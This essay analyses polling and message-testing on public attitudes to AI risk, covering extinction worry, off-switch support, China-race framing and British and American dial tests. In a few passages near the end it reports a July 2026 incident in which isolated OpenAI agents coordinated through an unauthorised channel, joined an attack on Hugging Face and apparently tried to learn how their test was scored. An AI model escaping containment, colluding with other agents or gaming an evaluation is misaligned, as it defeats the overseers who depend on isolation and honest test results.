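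People report more worry when the danger is described more loosely. In April 2025, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 56% of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity. YouGov polls about extinction, taken before and after, found well below that, at 37% and 43%. A threat to humanity's future could mean extinction, but it could also mean mass unemployment or children who never learn to think for themselves. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) first say that people "worry" about the threat and later that they "believe" in it, although a person can worry about a threat without believing it is real.

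YouGov conducted its poll in spring 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so it can't show how the public reacted. AP-NORC polled afterwards, in October, and about eight in ten adults thought it at least very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But in YouGov's spring poll, 80% were already very or somewhat concerned about declining human oversight. The questions differ, so they can't establish that opinion stayed the same, but the results suggest that the break-in had little room to raise the number of people who care about human control. It could still have made them care more, or made extinction seem more likely. Repeating YouGov's extinction question would be a better way to find out.

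### How likely people think it is

Asking people how likely extinction is, rather than how concerned they are, removes some ambiguity, but the answers still vary with the time frame. In spring 2023, YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a time frame, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities asked about two time frames and estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer for both was "not at all likely".

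The deadline clearly matters, because the same people gave higher answers for 50 years than for 10. It probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the answer options differed too, and "somewhat likely" may be easier to choose than "moderately likely". News headlines often drop such details. Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, about a survey by Yahoo and YouGov, gives no deadline more specific than "one day".

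In another American survey by Rethink Priorities, people estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports that the most common answer in that survey was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, so half of respondents gave at least that figure. A 15% chance of everyone dying this century is enormous, yet many people who would give a figure like that evidently wouldn't call extinction "likely", and they'd be using the word correctly. Polls that count only those who say "likely" therefore miss many people who think the danger is substantial.

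The 15% figure is only a rough guide, though. People rarely have to estimate the chance of human extinction, and some who have no idea may pick a round number that seems modest.

Rethink Priorities also looked for signs that people were hiding their real views, perhaps for fear of sounding unhinged. It asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, both above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Respondents may have been attributing to others a belief they didn't want to admit, or they may have been bad at guessing. Rethink Priorities says it can't tell which from its data.

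### Naming AI without a prompt

All of these questions mention AI, so they may give people the idea that AI could cause extinction. Elsey and Moss avoided this in a survey of 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024. They asked each person to type the three things that seemed most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list to choose from.

When asked about extinction, an estimated 9% of people named AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42% and pandemics with 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events got 25%. Elsey and Moss cite earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, which asked a similar open question and found that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

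In 2023, YouGov gave British people a list of causes and let them choose up to three. AI was chosen by 17%, roughly double the 9% who named it in the open survey. The real effect of prompting is probably larger, because most people in the open survey filled all three spaces, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two causes each. Other things being equal, the extra answers should have raised every cause's share in the open survey, and climate change did score higher there (58% against 38%). If AI's share had grown in proportion to the number of answers, it would have been about 25% (17 × 3/2) in the open survey.

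Elsey and Moss offer two possible reasons why people would choose AI from a list of extinction causes but not name it unprompted. They may not think of it until someone suggests it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out because it looks silly, and feel free to choose it once a pollster has listed it. Campaigners need to introduce the idea to the first group, but the second group already has it and needs to hear it from someone respectable.

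Americans who are shown a list of possible causes of extinction answer much as the British do. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 16% of Americans put AI among the three most likely causes. That placed it behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), pandemics (26%) and asteroids (22%), and one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis.

Questions that limit how many answers people can choose can also create a misleading partisan gap. In that YouGov poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for other answers. Elsey and Moss suspect the same effect in Britain, where supporters of the right-wing Reform UK tended to name AI most often. In the Massachusetts poll, where respondents didn't have to choose between AI and climate change, Eichen and colleagues found Democrats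 somewhat more worried than Republicans, by 60% to 53%.

People also rarely mention extinction when asked open-ended questions about AI itself. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that two-thirds of Americans didn't trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were that it produces false information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that there is too little control and regulation of it. The last reason overlaps with what AI safety researchers worry about, but people can want AI companies to be regulated more tightly without thinking that AI will escape human control.

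### Has concern about losing control halved?

Campaigners disagree about whether three years of warnings have made people more afraid of losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, which surveys the public about AI, wrote in November 2025 that concern was holding steady at around 60% in various polls. A 2026 forum post cites Seismic for the claim that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If that were true, it would be strong evidence that the warnings had failed or even backfired.

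The post doesn't quote the question behind either number, 67% or 36%. It attributes both to a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which matches Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. A single round of interviews can't show a fall over two years, so at least one of the numbers must come from somewhere else, quite possibly from a question with different wording or from different countries. Without the two original questions, there is no reason to treat the numbers as measuring the same thing, and campaigners shouldn't cite them as a trend.

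Pollsters can produce a gap nearly that large from one question in one survey. In summer 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 Americans how concerned they were about "loss of human oversight in AI use" (*People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, 2025).

| Answers counted as concern | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely concerned | 31% |
| Extremely or very concerned | 58% |
| Extremely, very or somewhat concerned | 85% |

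Concern is 27 points lower in the second row than in the first, though nobody had changed their mind. Verasight's headline figure is 85%, but its scale offered three degrees of concern and only one option for being unconcerned, which probably raised the total. YouGov's more balanced scale, with two options on each side, still produced 80% for a similar item.

The evidence that concern is steady is also weaker than it seems. Trippenbach and colleagues take their 60% from different polls, and similar results from different questions don't establish a trend. They acknowledge that the wider evidence is mixed, with some polls suggesting a decline in concern about AI's harms.

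YouGov's extinction question is better evidence about change because its wording stayed the same, though it covers only the United States and is about extinction rather than loss of control. Its results don't fit either account very well. Concern fell by about a fifth between April 2023 and the end of 2024, far less than half, and has since recovered.

### An off switch for an unlikely disaster

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. In the poll that Jain discusses, only 27% thought extinction likely. Even if everyone who thought extinction likely also wanted the off switch, they would account for at most 27 of the 86 points, so more than two-thirds of the support would come from people who don't expect AI to kill everyone. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate polls, but the gap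 is far too large for that to change the conclusion.

Precaution could explain why people want an off switch for AI even if they think extinction is unlikely. People buy fire extinguishers without expecting a fire, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% has good reason to want a way to turn AI off. An off switch would also be useful in smaller emergencies, such as an AI system breaking into other companies' computers. And many people expect AI to become very capable, even if they don't expect it to be deadly. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so.

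A more cynical explanation is that agreement is cheap. The question mentions no drawback, so agreement bias may account for much of the support.

A survey from May to July 2023 helps to test both explanations. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 1,099 American adults, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction averaged 3.86, slightly below the midpoint of 4. Support for banning the development of AI smarter than humans averaged 4.66. The same pattern appeared three years earlier, then, in a milder form and for a much more drastic policy.

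The survey also contained a pair of opposite statements, which makes it possible to estimate agreement bias. Respondents rated "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" at 4.90 on average, and the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support" at 3.40. If everyone had answered consistently, the two averages would add up to 8, because a person who gives one statement a 6 should give its opposite a 2. They add up to 8.30. Splitting the excess equally between the two statements gives a bias of 0.15 points each:

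(4.90 + 3.40 − 8) / 2 = 0.15.

Corrected support for slowing AI down is 4.75, still well above the midpoint. The bias may be larger for other statements, and some people may have misread the word "oppose". But habitual agreement seems to explain only a small part of the result.

If the precaution explanation is right, people who see more danger should want stricter rules, and they did. Bullock and colleagues combined the extinction statement with three others about harm into a single measure of perceived risk. Each rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.59 standard deviations in support for bans, after adjusting for demographic differences and for trust in government, AI companies and AI itself.

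Respondents who saw more risk tended to trust AI less (a correlation of −0.43), so most people were evidently paying attention to what they were agreeing with. People who agree with statements out of habit would score high on both risk and support for bans, which would create the same link between the two, but they would also have agreed with statements such as "I trust chatbots".

There is less evidence that people want precaution because of extinction in particular. Only one of the four statements in the risk measure mentions extinction, and the one about harm to future generations averaged much higher, at 5.07. In Rethink Priorities' poll of April 2023, people who saw a higher chance of extinction within 50 years were also more likely to support a pause on AI research. The link between that belief and support for regulation was too weak to rely on.

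Precaution therefore better explains why a majority wants an off switch, as long as it includes precaution against ordinary harms. The ease of agreeing with a poll question probably helps explain why the majority is so large, since policies in the same poll got less support when the Institute gave arguments on both sides. Even people who want to pause AI development are often thinking of something other than human survival. When JUST Capital, a research organisation, asked supporters of a pause what they would most want it to address, 21% chose data privacy and security, and 20% chose a category that combined AI safety, losing control and AI causing harm.

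## Questions that set safety against competition with China

American politicians cite losing to China more often than any other downside of AI rules. Announcing a Senate hearing on "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes him, argues that talk of an arms race narrows the range of rules that governments will consider, at home and in international negotiations.

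Rivalry with China is also a reason for strict rules. If advanced AI gives a country a military advantage, the US government has good reason to stop American companies selling the best chips to China, and to make AI companies guard their models against theft. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

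Support for keeping America ahead in AI depends on whether the question pairs it with tighter control of the technology or with faster development. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 71% of voters gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", while 17% preferred giving developers the freedom to innovate. When Fox News (2025) asked in December 2025 what the top priority of AI policy should be, only 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations", while 80% chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States".

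### Leading the world, and what people would give up for it

Most Americans favor US leadership in AI when the question mentions no drawbacks. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 people, of whom 72% rated American leadership at least 6 out of 10 for importance and 37% rated it 10. RAND took this as "a resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a competition America must win, which seems too strong because a 6 is barely above the middle of the scale. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which used verbal categories instead of numbers, found that 43% thought leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important and 22% not too or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% chose one of the top two categories, compared with 34% of Democrats.

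Gallup's 2025 survey asked adults to weigh AI rules against the speed of development. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% said the government should "maintain rules" on AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development. Only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have held both views (79 + 80 − 100).

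The word "maintain" probably helped, because it implies that the rules already exist and that the alternative is to remove them. Slower development is also a mild drawback, and many people would welcome it, while far fewer would welcome losing to China.

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might give up its lead to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority did. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, though more of them wanted it than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey, the firm had instead described the drawback as American companies becoming less competitive globally, and a majority in each party preferred stricter rules. Republicans may mind losing to China more than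 losing to foreigners in general, but their opinions could also have changed for other reasons in the year between the surveys.

Voters may also not think America has a lead to lose. Pew Research Center found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called them equal and 33% weren't sure. Even Republicans put China ahead, by 30% to 17%. People who think China is already winning may think that rules would do little further harm, or that America can't risk any more delay.

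Trump voters were much more divided in a poll by Politico, which asked whether they would prioritise making AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed faster, or developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement split 42% to 42%. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety.

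The poll asked about job losses and China separately, so respondents didn't have to weigh one against the other, although the headline contrasts them. It found that 51% of non-MAGA Trump voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, compared with 42% of MAGA voters. Fear of unemployment might explain why the non-MAGA voters are more cautious. They may also just be less attached to the administration's policies. Of the non-MAGA voters, 43% said it had done enough to ensure American leadership in AI, compared with 55% of MAGA voters. Only 13% of all Trump voters said the government should stay out of regulating AI.

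### How much difference naming China makes

Support for safety among Republicans and Trump voters is lower in the polls that bring in a foreign rival.

| Poll | Group | What safety competes with | Chose safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Republicans | Faster development | 79% |
| Balara, May 2026 | Republicans | Innovation | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Republicans | Helping American firms develop AI quickly, after a mention of foreign competitors | 62% |
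| Politico, May 2026 | Trump voters outside MAGA | Beating China | 54% |
| Politico, May 2026 | MAGA Trump voters | Beating China | 42% |

Support for safety among all Trump voters must lie between 42% and 54%, whatever share of them identify with MAGA. That is at least 23 points below the figure for Republicans in the Fox poll from the same month. Politico's reference to China doesn't account for the whole gap. Fox News (2026) described the alternative to protecting the public as promoting innovation "even if it increases risks to the public", which few people would choose. Almost nobody in the Fox poll was undecided, whereas 16% of MAGA voters chose neither of Politico's options. Trump voters and Republicans are also not quite the same group.

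Fox's own polls found the same 80% to 19% split in December, when the question named China, and in May, when it didn't. This seems to suggest that naming China made no difference, but the December question didn't say that careful development would let China win. It offered a lead over China as a different priority, so voters could easily choose caution while assuming that America would stay ahead anyway.

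The identical totals also conceal a reversal by age. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December, voters under 30 were more likely to favour caution than those aged 65 and over. In May, 66% of the younger group put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of the older group. Naming China is a plausible reason, because older people care far more about the race. In Pew's survey, 56% of those aged 65 and over thought American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. This is only a guess, because the rest of the wording changed too.

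The most direct comparison comes from a June 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, which asked the same people the same question twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50% and support for rapid development rose to 33%. When asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% chose Chinese leadership in AI and 36% chose rapid development at home (America's New Majority Project, 2024).

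A fall of 16 points is large, but there was no comparison group that answered the question twice without hearing about China. Some people may have changed their answer because being asked again made them think their first answer was wrong. Respondents also heard only the argument against limits. A reply in favor of limits might have won back many of those who switched, and limits were still 17 points ahead without one.

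Military questions show similar shifts. In the Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), 27% thought it a good idea to integrate more AI into military systems. The next question added that experts expected this to give the US a strategic advantage over China, and support among the same people rose to 38%. The share calling it a bad idea fell only from 24% to 20%, while "too soon to say" fell from 47% to 39%, so most of the net gain came from people who hadn't made up their minds. In 2023, support rose from 20% to 29% between the same two questions.

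Gallup found a bigger change on autonomous weapons. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% of Americans supported developing them and 48% opposed it. If other countries developed them first, 53% would support it and 32% would oppose it.

In its 2025 survey, the Program for Public Consultation found that 74% of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Respondents had first seen the argument that restraint could give enemies the upper hand, and majorities found the arguments against the treaty convincing. The answers above therefore don't mean that Americans want an arms race. Someone can sensibly want nobody to build such weapons and still want America to build them if others do. A domestic rule restrains only American companies, whereas under a treaty the other side at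 least promises restraint too. This may be why China is such a useful argument against domestic rules.

### Export controls and secure laboratories

Fear of China is a reason to support export controls, which restrict what companies may sell abroad. The AI Policy Institute asked about limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and told respondents that critics say controls could hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own AI industries. Overall, 64% supported the limits and 16% opposed them. Support was 72% among Republicans, 61% among Democrats and 59% among independents.

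The Reagan Institute's survey found almost the same support, 65%, for strictly limiting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but 31% were opposed. When asked to choose between two priorities for the chip trade, 55% of respondents chose preventing China's military from developing advanced AI, and 36% chose ensuring that American companies can sell their technology abroad.

Security can also be used to argue for regulating domestic companies. The AI Policy Institute asked poll respondents about requiring strong cybersecurity at companies that build powerful models, to stop foreign governments from obtaining the technology. The question included a warning about costly compliance, but 70% were in favour and 14% against. Support was 71% among Republicans, 65% among Democrats and 74% among independents.

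The cybersecurity rule was no more popular with Republicans than the bill requiring safety tests before release, which 72% of them supported in the same poll. Supporters of the testing bill also mentioned adversaries in their argument, alongside large-scale harm in general. The poll never described one rule both with and without the foreign threat, so it can't establish how much the threat adds to support or whether campaigners should present every rule to Republicans as protection against China.

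### Acting with other countries or alone

In a May 2026 Fox poll, 51% of voters said the United States should coordinate AI regulations with other countries, and 49% said it should act independently. The parties took opposite sides, as the first section described, and independents split 50% to 50%.

The word *coordinate* sounds rather like giving other governments a say, and the question included no reason to do it. A month later, the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards, comparing them to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation. Its question also included the objection that America would slow down "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Republicans still supported the standards by 49% to 33%, Democrats by 55% to 28% and independents by 60% to 16%.

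Republicans also seem happier working with partners they trust. When Gallup asked how America should develop AI, only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work independently, while 30% preferred a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, as did 58% of Democrats. The third option was a smaller group of close allies. The question was about building AI rather than regulating it, but the answers suggest that Fox's two options left out a compromise many Republicans would have liked.

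Republican voters will even support a deal with China if Trump makes it. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked 750 of them about Trump sitting down with China to "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence". Support was 77%, with 9% opposed. The question was worded as if the negotiation would succeed and America would set the global standard, so it measured enthusiasm for winning more than for compromise. Any real agreement would also face distrust of China. In the June 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep to limits on AI.

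*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people compared policies whose features varied at random. Respondents in both the United States and China preferred to give authority over AI to governments rather than companies. General support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

### Experiments on arms-race messages

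At least one survey experiment has randomly assigned arguments about an AI arms race between the United States and China. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group known as GovAI, published it in January 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT came out. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, all participants first read that analysts believed an arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

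- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant losing some American advantages.

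Most of the messages had little effect. The nationalist article didn't noticeably raise support for military investment or lower support for cooperation. The article with the Musk quotation reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but it isn't clear why, since the Hawking article contained the same warning about war and didn't have the same effect. Musk may have been the more persuasive messenger, or the details of his quotation may have mattered. People's answers about the two policies were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so they didn't treat the policies as opposites.

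The experiment can't show what happens when a politician brings up China in an argument about AI rules. Every group, including the control, read about the arms race, so GovAI (2019) could only compare arguments about it. Neither statement was about regulating companies, though one briefly mentioned common safety standards as a form of cooperation.

*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* reports an experiment in which some Chinese internet users were reminded of competition with America over AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They were more willing to share personal data with private companies than users who were not reminded, and nationalism was the likely reason. If Americans react in the same way, reminders of competition with China could make them more lenient towards their own AI companies. However, sharing data is very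 different from opposing safety tests, and the two publics may differ.

Neither experiment tests the claim that matters most in Washington, that voters will stop wanting AI rules once they hear that the rules help China. The trade-off polls can't settle it either. They show what people choose when a pollster presents the trade-off, but not how much China affects their answer or whether they believe the trade-off is real. A pollster could learn much more by asking 2,000 people whether they want mandatory safety testing, first telling a random half that it might let China take the lead. If support were around 75%, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about four points before weighting, easily small enough to detect a fall like the one in the 2024 poll.

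## Tests in which people rate or rank messages

Campaigners often choose their messages by asking people which ones they find convincing, because this costs far less than a randomised experiment. Asking people to rate each argument separately doesn't help much, because people approve of so many. A campaigner who can use only one slogan learns more from a ranking. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, asked Americans about developing AI at or above the level of human experts. Majorities thought its benefits were good reasons to develop it and its risks were good reasons not to.

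### Eighteen messages in order

The MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues was a joint project of the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They ran it online on 20 and 21 October 2025. The messages were all similar in length and covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

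With 15 sets of four, each person saw each of the 18 messages about 60 / 18 = 3.3 times, and the 1,063 respondents together saw it about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown.

A message that people chose as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times would score (1,200 − 600) / 3,543, or 0.17. If people chose at random, they would pick each message as best and as worst about 886 times each, for a score of zero. With 3,543 showings, chance would rarely move a score by more than about 0.02, or a little more after weighting. MaxDiff can therefore produce a fairly precise ranking from a modest sample.

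However, the scores of all 18 messages must add up to roughly zero, because everyone who picks a best message also picks a worst one. Some theme has to finish below average even if all 18 messages would get people to protest.

Messages about jobs came first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last.

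The ranking of themes varied between groups. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children. Women liked the messages about children more than men did, and people without children ranked that theme second. Inequality messages appealed most to people aged 25 to 34, while weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came second from last in some groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their results when they call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" in their summary.

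The results are also less tidy than the study's title, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggests. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic theme, beat the everyday themes of inequality and mental health. Mental health, which many people care about, did badly largely because of the one sentence about an AI therapist, so a single sentence could also have hurt existential risk's result.

Trippenbach and colleagues tried different tactics within the themes, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus and telling a story. They conclude that the theme matters more than the tactic, because messages about jobs and children did well with every tactic. That may be true, but with only three sentences per theme, it is hard to separate the effect of a tactic from the effect of its wording. They acknowledge that they tested a tiny share of the possible messages and recommend testing more.

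Their focus groups also give some reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. Someone who worries most about jobs might pick a message about jobs as the one most likely to make them act, and then take an evening course rather than do anything political.

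### Why extinction might have come last

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by dismissing the reminder or clinging more to what they already believe. People would then notice a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" without accepting it.

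They also argue that people are bad at understanding exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is about 1,000 times bigger after ten years, but most people guess far less. If AI systems help build better AI systems, progress could speed up in a similar way, so people who underestimate such growth will see no urgency.

Their remaining explanation is the self-reference effect, in which people remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves. On this account, job loss is easier to relate to than an AI takeover, because most people know someone who has lost a job and nobody has lived through a takeover.

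The study did not test any of these explanations. Trippenbach and colleagues say they inferred the explanations from research in other areas and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

Their results don't fit well with the idea that people turn away from reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are such reminders, but they did better than messages about inequality. Focus group participants also repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and Trippenbach and colleagues think such stories are among the best ways to engage the public.

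Trippenbach and colleagues address one awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and, they say, affected public opinion. They argue that Hiroshima and the Second World War had made such destruction real to its audience. This defends the self-reference explanation well, but it also implies that people will think about mass death when they can picture it, which makes the avoidance of thoughts about death less useful as an explanation.

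Poor understanding of exponential growth may well make people complacent, but there is no obvious reason it should weaken only extinction messages. Someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve should also underestimate how many jobs it will take.

A much simpler explanation than a psychological defence is that people prefer warnings they believe, and most don't expect AI to kill everyone. In the poll that Jain discusses, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, whereas 71% of Americans in Pew's June 2026 survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Researchers could separate disbelief from avoiding the thought of death by comparing responses to warnings about two AI disasters that people think equally unlikely, only one of which is deadly.

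Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a strategy that doesn't depend on which explanation is right. They want campaigners to start with jobs and children, then push for safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help prevent catastrophes. But they recognise that a campaign about children could lead only to age limits on chatbots. The ranking provides no evidence on this, because people ranked messages and weren't asked which laws they would support after reading them.

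### A warning and a real break-in

Dial tests by Engagious suggest that conservatives find catastrophic risk more plausible after hearing about something that has already happened. Liberals were fairly convinced by a July script with warnings from company leaders, but conservatives were not. The August script replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and both groups then found catastrophic risk plausible.

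The break-in happened in July 2026, during a test of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Engagious told participants a simpler story, in which a single model escaped and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified.

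It makes sense that an event would persuade people who distrust a prediction. A warning from Musk requires listeners to trust his judgment, and perhaps his motives, since he sells the technology. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) tested his claims about AI in May, including that it is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. Many respondents found the warnings convincing, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk. But people can believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it, so the poll doesn't explain why conservatives in the dial tests were unmoved.

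The second script also had the advantage over the first of admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants responded by bringing up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks this gave people a familiar reference point. Admitting the resemblance may also have weakened an obvious objection, in which case the admission deserves some of the credit given to the break-in.

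The groups were small, as focus groups are, and Engagious gives no group sizes or dial scores. If the August participants were a little more nervous about technology than the July ones, that alone would have made the second script look better. News coverage can't explain much of the change between rounds, because few participants had heard the news.

The break-in story seems to have changed what people thought could happen more than what they wanted the government to do, and it may not have been needed to win support for rules. In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. These included government tests of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents, an off switch and more local control over data centres. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general, and in the second round they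 accepted regulation only grudgingly.

The script also began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, before moving on to the break-in and future catastrophes. Campaigners who want to talk about jobs and those who want to talk about extinction could therefore both see the result as support. Engagious didn't test the same script in a different order, so its advice to start with current problems is still only a sensible guess.

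### Five recordings played to the British public

The research organisation Diffusion ran a much larger dial test in Britain in November and December 2025, before the break-in. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports the survey, which covered 2,911 adults. (Daniel Stone, Diffusion's director, is not the Stone who co-wrote the Institute for Family Studies report.) Respondents listened to five short recordings in random order while moving a dial between 0 and 100, where 50 was neutral. After each one, they also rated how persuasive it was.

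| Message | Dial after ten seconds | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies get consent from creators and pay them | 61.8 | 75.4 |
| Give a regulator power to test and switch off unsafe AI | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Give workers and unions a say over automation | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Keep increasingly powerful AI under human control | 53.9 | 70.4 |
| Support innovation with clear rules for serious threats | 62.5 | 67.1 |

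The message about long-term risk said that experts warn AI could surpass human intelligence, design bioweapons or trigger systems that people can't control. It didn't mention extinction but ended by warning that "we may not get another chance". Its dial score was the lowest both after ten seconds and at the end of the recording, when it was 66.1. It ranked fourth in the ratings afterwards, five points behind the copyright message and three points ahead of the pitch for innovation.

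Stone concludes that people don't engage with arguments about long-term risk while listening, but find them more persuasive on reflection. However, in most groups the other four messages also got higher ratings afterwards than their average dial scores. And because the dial and the rating are separate instruments, a rating above the dial score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone reconsidered the message.

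It isn't clear what a low dial score means. When the message about workers reached the claim that global corporations want to replace British workers with AI, some groups turned their dials below 50. Stone interprets this as dislike of the prospect, not of the message, and says this part was working as intended. The same could be true of the long-term message, which begins by saying that AI will reshape people's lives and is developing without oversight. The innovation message begins with technology that works for people and faster care from the National Health Service, so it is not surprising that people turned the dial up.

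The scripts differed not only in theme but also in whether they blamed anyone and how specific their proposals were. The copyright message blamed American technology firms led by billionaires for taking people's work without payment. At the line "That's not progress, it's robbery", the average dial score rose 11.6 points in eight seconds, the steepest climb in any of the recordings. The regulator message gained between 11 and 18 points in every group as it reached its specific proposal. The long-term message didn't blame anyone in particular, and its only request was that the government "build safeguards".

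Stone argues that the strongest predictor of whether a message works is whether it names someone responsible, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. Five scripts are far too few to establish that. If Stone is right, extinction messages don't have to do badly, because a campaigner could name the companies trying to build AI smarter than people, describe how they might lose control of it and propose a law to stop them. Neither Stone nor Trippenbach and colleagues compared a message like that with a vaguer one.

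In focus groups in April 2026, British participants mostly wanted to talk about harms they could already see. One woman called the warning about loss of control "scaremongering" and compared it to fears about computers failing in the year 2000. Another said you could just pull the plug out. Engagious found similar scepticism among American conservatives before it told them about the break-in, but nobody has published a repeat of the British test since July.

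The British report also includes several exercises under the heading of A/B testing, which normally means comparing two versions on randomly chosen groups. In most of them, respondents instead answered the same question before and after seeing information about how favourably people view AI companies. Support for stricter rules grew. For example, the margin favouring a requirement for creators' permission over allowing companies access to copyrighted work rose from 42 to 52 points. No group answered twice without seeing the information, so some of the rise could come from repeating the question.

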